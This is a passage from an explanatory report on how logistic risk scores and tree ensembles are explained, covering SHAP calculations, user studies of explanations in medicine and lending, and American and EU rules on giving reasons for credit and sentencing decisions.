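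Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported a similar result in *Science Advances* in 2018. Their model used only age and number of earlier convictions, and it was about as accurate as COMPAS. They repeatedly fitted it to 80% of the Broward County defendants and tested it on the other 20%, so equivant was mistaken when it objected that they had probably developed and tested the model on the same people, which would exaggerate its accuracy. They did not test it in another county, but a model with two predictors has little room to overfit thousands of cases.

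## How is one person's score explained, and does the explanation help its users?

A doctor who sees that the 70-year-old in the readmission model has a 13.0% risk may want to know why it is so high. An answer needs a comparison, because a risk is only high relative to someone else's. Let the reference be a 60-year-old with one earlier admission, no diabetes and normal albumin, whose log-odds are −3.25 and whose risk is 3.7%. The two patients' log-odds differ by 1.35, and the coefficients divide this gap exactly:

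| Predictor | Patient | Reference | Difference | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 70 | 60 | 1 decade | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Earlier admissions | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Diabetes | Yes | No | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Low albumin | No | No | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | | **1.35** |

Diabetes accounts for 44% of the gap, the extra admission for 33% and age for 22%. Nothing is left over, and the doctor can check the sum with a pencil. But the order of the reasons depends on the reference patient:

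| Reference patient (normal albumin) | Reference risk | Age | Admissions | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, one admission, no diabetes | 3.7% | 0.30 | 0.45 | **0.60** |
| 50, no admissions, no diabetes | 1.8% | 0.60 | **0.90** | 0.60 |
| 50, one admission, diabetes | 5.0% | **0.60** | 0.45 | 0 |

All three rows are correct, but each has a different main reason. A lender that must explain why it refused a loan should therefore choose the reference applicant in advance, so that it cannot pick whichever one produces the most convenient reasons.

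A what-if explanation changes one input and recalculates the risk. With one earlier admission instead of two, the patient's log-odds would be −2.35 and the risk 8.7%. The doctor can also work backwards from a threshold. If the hospital phones every patient above 10%, this patient's log-odds would have to fall by 0.297 to drop off the list. Having one fewer admission, not having diabetes or being ten years younger would each be enough, though the last only just, at 9.98%. The patient can't make any of these changes, but a loan applicant can pay down a card balance. A what-if then shows how the score would change, though not whether the applicant would be more likely to repay. Anyone who can run an ensemble can do the same recalculation, but its predicted risk changes in steps, so finding a large enough change takes trial and error.

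As with odds ratios, equal contributions in log-odds can change the risk by different amounts. The second admission's contribution of 0.45 adds 4 percentage points to this patient's risk, but it would add 11 points to a risk of 50%.

This makes it harder to divide the gap of 9.3 percentage points between the patient's risk and the 60-year-old's among age, admissions and diabetes. If the doctor starts with the 60-year-old's values and changes age to match the patient's first, then admissions, then diabetes, the change in diabetes adds 5.4 points. If diabetes is changed first, it adds only 2.9. Averaging over all six possible orders gives 2.1 points for age, 3.1 for admissions and 4.1 for diabetes, which again add up to 9.3.

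### SHAP values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this kind of averaging in 1953, as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among players who add different amounts to different teams. Several researchers had already applied it to predictive models when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave it the name SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. Write v(S) for the model's prediction when only the predictors in the group S take the person's own values. With d predictors in all, the SHAP value of predictor i is

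φᵢ = sum over all groups S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of predictors in the group. The second bracket is the amount that i adds to the group. The first is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

A small tree shows how the formula handles an interaction. Suppose the tree predicts a 10% risk for patients with fewer than two earlier admissions, 20% for those with two or more and normal albumin, and 40% for those with two or more and low albumin. The patient has many admissions and low albumin, and the reference has neither. The four predictions are v(neither) = 10, v(admissions) = 20, v(albumin) = 10 and v(both) = 40. With two predictors there are two orders, each with a weight of one half:

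Admissions: ½ (20 − 10) + ½ (40 − 10) = 20 points

Albumin: ½ (10 − 10) + ½ (40 − 20) = 10 points

The SHAP values add up to the 30-point difference between the patient and the reference. Another method, occlusion, sets one predictor at a time back to its reference value. It gives 30 points to admissions and 20 to albumin. These total 50 because occlusion counts the interaction twice. SHAP splits the interaction equally between the two predictors by convention.

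Lundberg and Lee defend the convention with a theorem. Among methods that add up one contribution per predictor, only Shapley's has all three of these properties: the contributions sum to the prediction, an absent predictor gets zero, and a predictor's credit does not fall if the model changes so that the predictor adds at least as much to every group. LIME, an earlier method that fits a small linear model to the predictions around one person, can violate the first or the third. The theorem determines how to divide the credit once v is known, but not how to define v when some predictors are "absent".

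Software usually compares the person with a background sample of people, and not with a single reference. In the most common version, v(S) is the average prediction when the predictors outside S take the values of each background person in turn. For a linear model, adding predictor j to a group replaces its average term with the person's own term. Everything else cancels, so the change is the same in every order:

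φⱼ = wⱼ × (xⱼ − mean of xⱼ)

where wⱼ is the coefficient. Suppose the hospital's patients have an average age of 65 and 1.2 earlier admissions, and that 30% have diabetes and 20% have low albumin. The 70-year-old's SHAP values are then 0.15 for age, 0.36 for admissions, 0.42 for diabetes and −0.18 for albumin. They sum to 0.75, which takes the average log-odds of −2.65 up to −1.9. Normal albumin now counts as a reason for a lower risk, because a fifth of the other patients don't have it.

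Lundberg and Lee start the sum in this formula from the model's intercept, which is a slip. Here that would give −4.0 + 0.75 = −3.25, a risk of 3.7% instead of 13.0%. The sum is correct only if it starts from the average prediction. With that corrected, anyone who has a logistic score's coefficients and the average of each predictor can calculate its SHAP values in a spreadsheet.

### What tree SHAP calculates, and what the analyst still chooses

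Most other models need far more work. With the 46 predictors of the pneumonia data, a single SHAP value would require about 35 trillion groups, so general-purpose SHAP software samples some of them and estimates the rest. For trees there is an exact shortcut, which *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) sets out. A mixture of the patient and the reference reaches a given leaf only if certain predictors come from the patient and certain others from the reference. Predictors that the path never tests don't matter, and the credit depends only on the leaf's value and how many predictors must come from each person. In the small tree, the algorithm credits each leaf's risk as follows:

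| Leaf | Risk | Needed from the patient | Needed from the reference | Credit to admissions | Credit to albumin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than two admissions | 10% | – | Admissions | −10 | 0 |
| Two or more, normal albumin | 20% | Admissions | Albumin | +10 | −10 |
| Two or more, low albumin | 40% | Both | – | +20 | +20 |
| **Total** | | | | **20** | **10** |

The algorithm does this for every tree and every background person, then sums over the trees and averages over the people. The result is exact for that ensemble and that background sample, and a second run gives the same numbers. For boosted trees, the values usually divide up the log-odds, so they have the same unit as a logistic score's contributions.

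The analyst still has to choose the background sample and decide how to treat correlated predictors. Suppose the background is 100 patients, of whom 50 have few admissions and normal albumin, 10 have few admissions and low albumin, 10 have many admissions and normal albumin, and 30 have many admissions and low albumin. Their average risk under the tree is 20%, so the SHAP values must now add up to 20 points. Calculating them requires a predicted risk for someone known to have many admissions but whose albumin is unknown. Marginal SHAP averages over the albumin values of all 100 patients, 40% of whom have low albumin, and gives 28%. Conditional SHAP uses only the 40 patients who also have many admissions, 75% of whom have low albumin, and gives 35%.

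Tree SHAP also has a path-dependent version that needs no background sample. It fills the gaps with the number of training patients who went down each branch. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) explains that this version was meant to estimate the conditional values but does so imperfectly, and *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) traces the problem to a hidden assumption that the splitting variables are independent of the others. If the same 100 patients serve for every version, the points come out like this:

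| Version | Admissions | Low albumin |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 13 | 7 |
| Conditional | 11.25 | 8.75 |
| Path-dependent | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Path-dependent, same predictions but albumin tested first | 7.75 | 12.25 |

The last row shows a problem with the path-dependent version. Rearranging the tree to put albumin at the top changes nobody's prediction, but it makes albumin the main reason in this version. The marginal and conditional values stay the same because they depend on the predictions, not on the tree's layout.

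Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the marginal and conditional versions agree only when the predictors are independent. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) repeats the usual shorthand that marginal values are "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data". Marginal values rely on the model's predictions for combinations of predictor values that may never occur together. *RelShap* (2026) says that the default version of Kernel SHAP, the best-known general-purpose program, has this problem. Conditional values require the analyst to estimate how all the predictors vary together, for example by assuming that they follow a bell-shaped joint distribution.

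*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) notes that conditional values can also credit a predictor that the model never uses. Suppose the readmission model uses the hospital's count of earlier admissions and ignores the insurer's count, but the two always match. If the patient has one admission more than average, the marginal version gives 0.45 to the hospital's count and nothing to the insurer's, while the conditional version gives 0.225 to each. An auditor checking whether a lender's formula uses ethnicity needs the marginal version, but one looking for proxies might learn more from the conditional version. The same choice applies to a logistic score, since the formula φⱼ = wⱼ × (xⱼ − mean) gives the marginal values, and the conditional values differ when predictors are correlated.

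### Explanations that disagree

Explanation methods leave many choices open, so they often give different reasons for the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models and found frequent disagreement. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% had met the problem in their daily work, and the researchers found no principled way that people resolved it. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which explanation is correct without first stating the assumptions, and they offer a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

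Sampling is another source of disagreement. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the person fixed and reran SHAP with new random background samples of 100 people. On a large credit dataset with a neural network, the main reason differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. In their opening example, the top three reasons for an applicant, Alice, were the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan in one run, but savings, checking account status and credit history in another. Alice's case is unusual for its dataset, where the main reason kept first place in about 96% of runs.

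The contributions themselves changed very little in these tests. The rankings probably changed because several contributions were almost equal, so a lender could avoid much of this instability by reporting amounts and treating near-ties as ties. Replacing the random sample with 100 profiles, each summarizing a cluster of similar applicants, made the reruns agree much more closely, but the top three reasons then often differed from those based on the full background data. Hwang and colleagues also tested tree ensembles, but with the general-purpose software. A lender that uses marginal tree SHAP and a fixed background sample gets the same explanation every time, though the explanation still depends on who is in the sample.

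Explanations can also differ when models make the same prediction, and this affects logistic regression too. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, fitted four tree ensembles and a logistic regression to each of 24 datasets, then compared their SHAP rankings for people who received the same yes-or-no prediction from all five models. Average agreement was 0.68 between two tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. In census data on income, the top-ranked features were marital status, family relationship and occupation for XGBoost, and education, sex and age for the logistic regression.

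These figures probably overstate the difference. Two models count as agreeing even if one puts a person at 51% and the other at 95%, and Thackshanaramana used tree SHAP for the ensembles but Kernel SHAP for the logistic regression. In the paper's central experiment, Thackshanaramana refits XGBoost with different random seeds, gets identical explanations, and takes this as proof that chance in the fitting plays no part. But XGBoost does no random sampling by default, so the refitted models were presumably identical.

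The direction of the result is still plausible, because a logistic regression without interaction terms spreads an interaction's effect over other predictors. The result limits how useful an exact explanation is to an applicant. The contributions correctly show how the lender's formula reached the score, but another formula that leads to the same decision might produce different reasons and different advice on what to change.

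Some models combine the two kinds of explanation. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) adds a boosted correction to a logistic scorecard. The coefficients explain the score unless the correction is large, in which case the lender also needs tree SHAP. In survey data from four East African countries, the share of people in this less transparent group was 18 percentage points higher among rural than urban people, and 32 points higher among people with at most primary education than among the better educated.

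Part of this gap may be an artifact of how Kanziga and colleagues measure transparency. They divide the logistic probability of having a bank account, the outcome in the survey, by the sum of that probability and the size of the correction. With a correction of 0.05, someone with a probability of 0.60 scores 0.92, which they class as fully interpretable, but someone with a probability of 0.10 scores 0.67, which they class as driven by machine learning. Groups who seldom have bank accounts would therefore tend to fall in the second class even if their corrections were no larger.

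### An experiment with visible and hidden models

An exact explanation can fail to help the person who reads it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some participants had a model with two predictors, bathrooms and square footage, and others had one with eight. Within each group, some saw the coefficients and others only the prediction. All participants saw the same apartments, and for ordinary apartments the predictions were also the same, so only the presentation varied.

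The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After ten practice apartments, those with a model guessed what it would predict for a new apartment, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. This let the researchers measure three things:

- **Understanding.** People who could see the two-predictor model were the best at guessing its predictions.
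- **Reliance.** These people followed the model no more closely than people who had the hidden eight-predictor model. Participants with a model did better than those without one, but on average they would have done better still by copying its predictions.
- **Detecting errors.** One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom and priced it far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

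A second experiment, with 750 people and apartment prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results. In both experiments, among the groups that had a model, the one that saw all eight coefficients made the largest pricing errors on ordinary apartments, larger even than those of people who saw none of the coefficients.

The other two experiments investigated the cause. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before learning that a model existed, then revised their estimates. Visible coefficients made no difference to how well they corrected the mistakes. In the fourth, 800 people saw either the usual screen or one with a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible coefficients again made people worse at correcting the mistakes, but only without the warning.

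Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients overloaded people with information, so they didn't notice that the apartment was unusual. That fits the warning's effect, but the fourth experiment used only the two-predictor model, and two coefficients are not much information. Perhaps people who could see how the model calculated the price were more inclined to accept it.

Seeing the model's coefficients made users more likely to miss its weak spot, but these users were laypeople working with one linear model on one task. Doctors or loan officers might behave differently. The visible formula did help the researchers, who found the weak spot by noticing the large coefficient for bathrooms and designing an apartment to exploit it. They say this would have been harder with a black box.

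*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* found that people could imitate a visible model more easily when it had fewer predictors, but being able to imitate a model is only one kind of understanding. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), people used explanations to judge which of two black boxes was more accurate. The number of predictors shown had no detectable effect on their success. The simplest explanation method, a penalized linear regression, worked best.

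### Trials with clinicians and lenders

Clinicians often like explanations, but it is harder to measure whether explanations improve their decisions. The heart specialists and other staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* praised the bars and colors of SHAP charts, although one said they did not know what a SHAP value was. Another was pleased that the top predictor was the one they would have guessed. This reaction is natural but risky, because a prediction can be wrong for a patient even when the explanation lists familiar reasons.

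The format of an explanation may matter more than the method used to produce it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tested explanations of QCancer, a regression-based cancer risk score, on members of the public and medical students. Both groups reported better understanding and more trust with occlusion than with SHAP. When the researchers accounted for format, the only clear advantage was for occlusion written as text over SHAP drawn as a chart, so readers seem mainly to have preferred text. The study measured how well people felt they understood the explanations, not whether they understood them correctly.

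In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products before surgery and could revise them after seeing a model's advice. They accepted the advice more readily when it came with an explanation in clinical terms than when it came alone or with SHAP values only. Greater acceptance benefits patients only when the advice is good.

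Trials that include wrong advice are more informative. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, clinicians chose antidepressants with and without a model's recommendation. Their average accuracy was 35.7% without one and 26.2% when they received a wrong recommendation with an explanation that listed the patient's relevant features. This drop is measured against no advice, so it doesn't prove that a wrong recommendation does more harm with an explanation than without one. When the recommendation was right, explanations made no significant difference.

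A larger trial by Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2023, separated the effect of explanations from that of predictions. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians received AI predictions with explanations and 231 received predictions alone, for patients with acute respiratory failure. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3. Explanations did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy, which suggests that they did not help clinicians recognize a bad model.

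Expertise seems to offer some protection against wrong explanations. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a trial in *Nature Medicine* in which laypeople and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. When the AI was wrong, its answer alone cut laypeople's accuracy by 14.6%, and its answer with a language model's written explanation cut it by 21.1%. Physicians resisted wrong explanations better. The explanations did not make them significantly more accurate than the answer alone did, but their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

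Other studies found that people made better decisions with explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% balanced accuracy (the mean of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions) with AI predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations, though 20 of them got worse while 34 improved. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports a much larger gain among factory workers inspecting products, whose median error rate was five times lower with explanations than with a black box.

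These are image tasks, where an explanation can highlight the defect for the user to look at. A doctor can't inspect a contribution of 0.45 for an earlier admission in the same way, so the gains may not carry over to risk scores. None of these trials compared users given a visible logistic score with users given an ensemble and SHAP values, which is the choice a hospital faces.

Lending studies are closer to risk scores, but they can overcount reliance. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) counted participants as relying on the AI whenever their loan decision matched its prediction, even if they would have made the same decision without it. Asking for a decision both before and after the advice, as in the third apartment experiment, avoids this problem.

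How an institution tells its staff to use a score may matter as much as the explanation. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu, an information systems researcher, in which working loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations than when they accepted them automatically. A bank could give the same instruction with either a logistic score or an ensemble.

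Some users would rather not see an explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's default predictions to decide on real $10,000 loans. When explanations revealed that the AI penalized women or non-White borrowers, participants overrode its most profitable recommendation more often. But when their bonus depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Harvard D3, a research institute, reports that this avoidance almost disappeared when the explanations contained arbitrary details instead of demographic ones, so participants were avoiding the moral conflict rather than the extra reading.

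A second experiment left out fairness and measured how much participants would pay for an explanation. The AI had labeled a loan high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the applicant's employment. Participants offered too little because they failed to foresee how an explanation would combine with what they already knew. For example, a loan officer who knows the applicant spent those two years at university could discount the label, but only after learning that it was based on the gap.

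## Do laws and regulators treat a logistic score differently from an ensemble?

Laws and regulators mostly treat the two alike. The main legal duties attach to the decision a score supports, such as refusing a loan, and a lender has these duties whether it uses a logistic score or an ensemble. The type of model matters directly in two documents, the American guidance on how banks should manage their models and the European Union's AI Act. The wording of both leaves room to argue about how to classify a logistic score.

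### The American duty to give reasons

Lenders in the United States must give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending on grounds such as race, sex and age, and Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976. It also applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit. Under Regulation B, which puts the Act into effect, the reasons must be "specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action", so a lender can't simply write that the applicant's score was too low. The lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must either give the reasons or explain how to get them.

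Congress expected that lenders who had to explain their decisions would be less likely to discriminate, and that applicants who knew the reasons could correct a mistake or improve their credit.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers the regulation and publishes an official commentary on it. Under its *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives must be factors it actually scored and must include every principal one. There is no fixed number, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must name a factor even if its connection with repayment is obscure, as with "age of automobile". It need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

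A lender with a scorecard could tell the applicant how many points they lost for their short residence and how many more years would have been enough. But the law requires only the name of the factor, which a lender with an ensemble can also supply if it has a sound way of choosing it.

Outside credit, Americans often have no right to be told why they were rejected. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, notes that a landlord who rejects a tenant because of a consumer report must disclose that a report was used and who supplied it, but not what in it caused the rejection. The same applies to a bank that refuses to open an account. A rejected tenant is therefore owed the same limited disclosure whether the screening company used a logistic score or an ensemble.

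### How lenders draw reason codes from a scorecard

Lenders usually keep a list of standard phrases, each with a code, and print the ones for the factors that hurt the applicant most. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to find these factors. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who barely passed or for all applicants. An invented scorecard with a pass mark of 150 illustrates both methods.

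| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 30 | 48 | **18** | 45 | 15 |
| Card balances | 25 | 38 | 13 | 45 | **20** |
| Length of residence | 20 | 27 | 7 | 26 | 6 |
| Length of credit history | 45 | 40 | −5 | 42 | −3 |
| **Total** | **120** | **153** | **33** | **158** | **38** |

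This applicant lost the most points on late payments when compared with people who just passed, but on card balances when compared with everyone. The notice would probably list the same three factors either way. On a scorecard with fifteen factors, though, the choice of comparison group could also change which factors are listed.

The comparison with people who just passed is closer to what a refused applicant wants to know. If this applicant matched that group's averages on late payments and card balances, the total would rise by 31 points to 151, just enough for approval. The comparison with all applicants appeals to anyone who also uses machine learning, because each shortfall on a scorecard is exactly the factor's SHAP value with the sign reversed, measured in points and with all applicants as the background sample.

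Regulation B does not fix the reference group, so lenders still have some freedom to choose convenient reasons. They may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. A lender that committed to one method in advance would at least be unable to tailor the reasons to each applicant.

Scorecards often give a blank field its own bin, which may carry few points. But under the commentary, a lender that scores an incomplete application can't give missing information as the reason for refusal. It also can't leave out a principal reason. The lender can probably meet both requirements by naming the factor, such as "length of employment", since it doesn't have to explain how the factor counted. The applicant may then never realize that filling in the blank could have changed the result.

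Some lenders combine a score with human judgment. If an applicant fails at the scoring stage, the reasons the lender gives must come from the score. If the score lands in a gray band and a loan officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's judgment. If the lender refuses an applicant under an automatic rule, such as one triggered by bankruptcy, it must give that rule as the reason.

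A logistic score makes all this easy to calculate, but the reasons it produces make sense only if its coefficients do. If two correlated predictors have coefficients with opposite signs, the lender may have to tell an applicant that a factor counted against them even though that factor, by itself, doesn't predict higher risk. The notice would describe the score accurately and satisfy the law, but it would give the applicant a false idea of how that factor relates to credit risk.

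### Reason codes from an ensemble

An ensemble has no separate points for each factor, so a lender can't apply either of the commentary's methods directly. In May 2022, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* set out the agency's view that the duty to give reasons applies equally to every credit decision, whatever the technology. Under the circular, a lender could not use an algorithm that was too complex for it to give specific and accurate reasons, and it could not claim as a defense that it didn't understand its own model.

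The CFPB thus left black-box models legal as long as lenders could explain the models' decisions accurately. In a footnote, it wrote that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models".

The warning fits methods that approximate the model with a simpler one, because the approximation may be wrong for the applicant in question. It fits tree SHAP less well, because that method's results are exact for the ensemble and the chosen background sample. If the background were people who barely passed, the method would be the natural counterpart of the first comparison in the table. On a scorecard it would give the same results as that comparison, so there is a good argument that it is acceptable. On an ensemble with interactions, however, there is no official answer to compare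 the results with, and "substantially similar" has no clear meaning.

The instability of explanations matters less for a notice, which lists several reasons and need not state how much each one contributed. If a new background sample makes late payments and card balances swap ranks, the applicant may receive the same notice. A lender would have a problem if the new sample brought in different factors, as happened to Alice in Hwang and colleagues' example.

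The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The National Consumer Law Center says this mass withdrawal was not based on the merits and argues that the circular's reasoning is still valuable. The Center advocates for borrowers, so it has an interest in that view, but the circular was an interpretation of existing law. The Act and Regulation B still require specific reasons, and neither exempts complex models. Lenders no longer have the regulator's published position on algorithms, including its doubts about post-hoc explanations.

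The CFPB amended Regulation B twice in 2026, but neither amendment appears to have changed the duty to give applicants reasons. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the April rule removed the "effects test", narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted lending programs aimed at particular groups. The May rule removed the reasons for refusal from the small-business loan data that lenders must report to the regulator. Those reports are separate from the notices that applicants receive.

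Under the effects test, also called disparate impact, a lender could be liable for a practice that put one group at a disadvantage, even without any intent to discriminate. The test was meant to catch proxies like the postal-district term in the invented lending model. The new rule removing it took effect on July 21, 2026, according to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. The CFPB now holds that ECOA doesn't recognize this kind of liability. An auditor can still find the proxy easily in a logistic score and with more work in an ensemble, but under this federal rule the lender has less reason to look.

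### Does a spreadsheet contain a "model"?

American bank regulators also want banks to control the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. Their main guidance was a 2011 letter known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. In April 2026 it was replaced by the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The new guidance is numbered Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC and SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve, as American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* explains.

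The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announces the guidance, defines a model as any complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. The definition excludes "simple arithmetic calculations, such as those found within spreadsheets", as well as rule-based processes and software with no such theory behind their design or use.

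Putting a logistic score in Excel does not change whether it is a model. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and gives spreadsheets only as an example, and the same coefficients would do the same job in a large banking system. A bank might still think the exclusion covers the readmission sheet, which uses only multiplication, addition and one exponential. It helps to check each part of the definition against the score and two other things a bank might keep in a spreadsheet.

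| Part of the definition | Total of a borrower's debts | Points that a manager made up | Fitted logistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns data into a quantitative estimate | No, it adds known amounts | Arguably, if staff treat the total as a measure of risk | Yes, a probability of default |
| Applies statistical, economic or financial theory | No | Probably not | Yes, in fitting the coefficients to past loans |
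| Complex | No | No | Open to argument |

The score clearly meets the first two parts. The theory is in the fitting, which estimated each coefficient with the others held fixed, and the worksheet contains only the result. Converting the coefficients to whole-number points doesn't remove that theory, because a points table is a rule-based process whose design is based on statistics.

Whether a five-number score counts as a model therefore depends on how the word "complex" is read. The 2011 definition did not contain that word, so a bank now has a better case for leaving such a score out of its list of models. But the agencies listed the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring models among the documents they were replacing, which suggests that they see credit scoring as part of the subject. A bank would also struggle to defend exempting a score used to decide thousands of loans from review just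 because the score is short. It is safer to treat the score as a model and give it a modest review.

The answer may matter little in practice, because the guidance is not enforceable and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas a score kept in a spreadsheet is probably more common at smaller ones. They also want validation to be proportionate to a model's complexity and its importance to the bank, according to *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. A logistic score could therefore need less checking than an ensemble used for the same loans. This is one of the few places where American regulators favor simple models, but a bank that relied on the formula's simplicity alone would miss faults in the input data, like the one in the QRISK2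 calculator.

The guidance covers tree ensembles. The agencies excluded only generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which acts with some independence, because they considered these technologies new and fast-changing.

### Consequences instead of technique

In November 2026 the OCC added a framework for its examiners that covers AI in ordinary banking activities, including credit decisions. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) takes its title from a recent executive order and uses the term to mean the same technologies as "artificial intelligence". A bank may classify each use by its potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and how much authority the technology is given, rather than by how sophisticated it is, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A logistic score that refuses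 mortgages without human review could then rank as riskier than an ensemble that sorts incoming mail.

The framework is no more enforceable than the April guidance, but banks usually comply closely with such documents, Schroeder (2026) reported for Reuters in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*. Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and the OCC accepts that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain.

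Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tighter financial regulation, objects that the OCC's AI guidance for banks ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Such refusals would already break Regulation B, and the OCC's position is that AI leaves banks' legal obligations unchanged. The objection is stronger as a point about enforcement, because applicants can't easily tell whether the reasons in a notice are the true ones, while examiners with access to the model can.

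States can go further. Colorado's amended AI law takes effect in January 2027, and the state's Department of Law has adopted accompanying rules. The rules expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection and set out when a company may decline a consumer's request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Lenders must therefore consider automated decisions on existing accounts as well as new applications.

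A right to human review is more useful when the reviewer can follow the model. If a lender recorded two late payments by mistake, a reviewer using a scorecard can correct the entry and read off how many points the error took from the score. With an ensemble, the reviewer can rerun the model on the corrected data if the lender provides a tool for this. In either case, the reviewer also needs the authority to overrule the result.

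### What can courts make the owner of a secret model reveal?

Defendants in American criminal courts have weaker protection than loan applicants. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis argued that a Wisconsin judge had violated his right to due process by considering his COMPAS score at sentencing. He said he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy because the formula was a trade secret. The state's Supreme Court rejected the argument, noting that Loomis could check the inputs, which came from his own answers and public records. It also ruled that judges must receive written warnings about the tool's limits and may not let the score determine the sentence.

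Checking the inputs is useful but may achieve little. Glenn Rodríguez couldn't show the parole board how much a wrong input had changed his score. He could have done so without seeing the secret formula, if he had been allowed to rerun it with the corrected answer.

The Court of Justice of the European Union set a stricter standard for explaining credit scores in February 2025. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to such automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that this means a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data.

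Handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

Under this judgment, a lender that publishes a logistic score's coefficients must still explain the decision in plain terms. An expert could use the coefficients to check the calculation, but most refused customers would learn little from a list of log-odds. The lender could write, for example, that the application would have succeeded with one late payment instead of three. It can work this out by subtraction with a scorecard or by some trial and error with an ensemble, so both can comply. Explanations taken from a separate imitation model look more doubtful, because they may not describe the procedure "actually applied".

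A trade secret is not automatically grounds for refusing the request. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal one, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing rights case by case. Loomis had no comparable procedure for testing how COMPAS reached his score.

Credit agencies can't avoid these duties just by leaving the final decision to someone else. In an earlier case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court ruled in December 2023 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

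### Is logistic regression "AI" in Europe?

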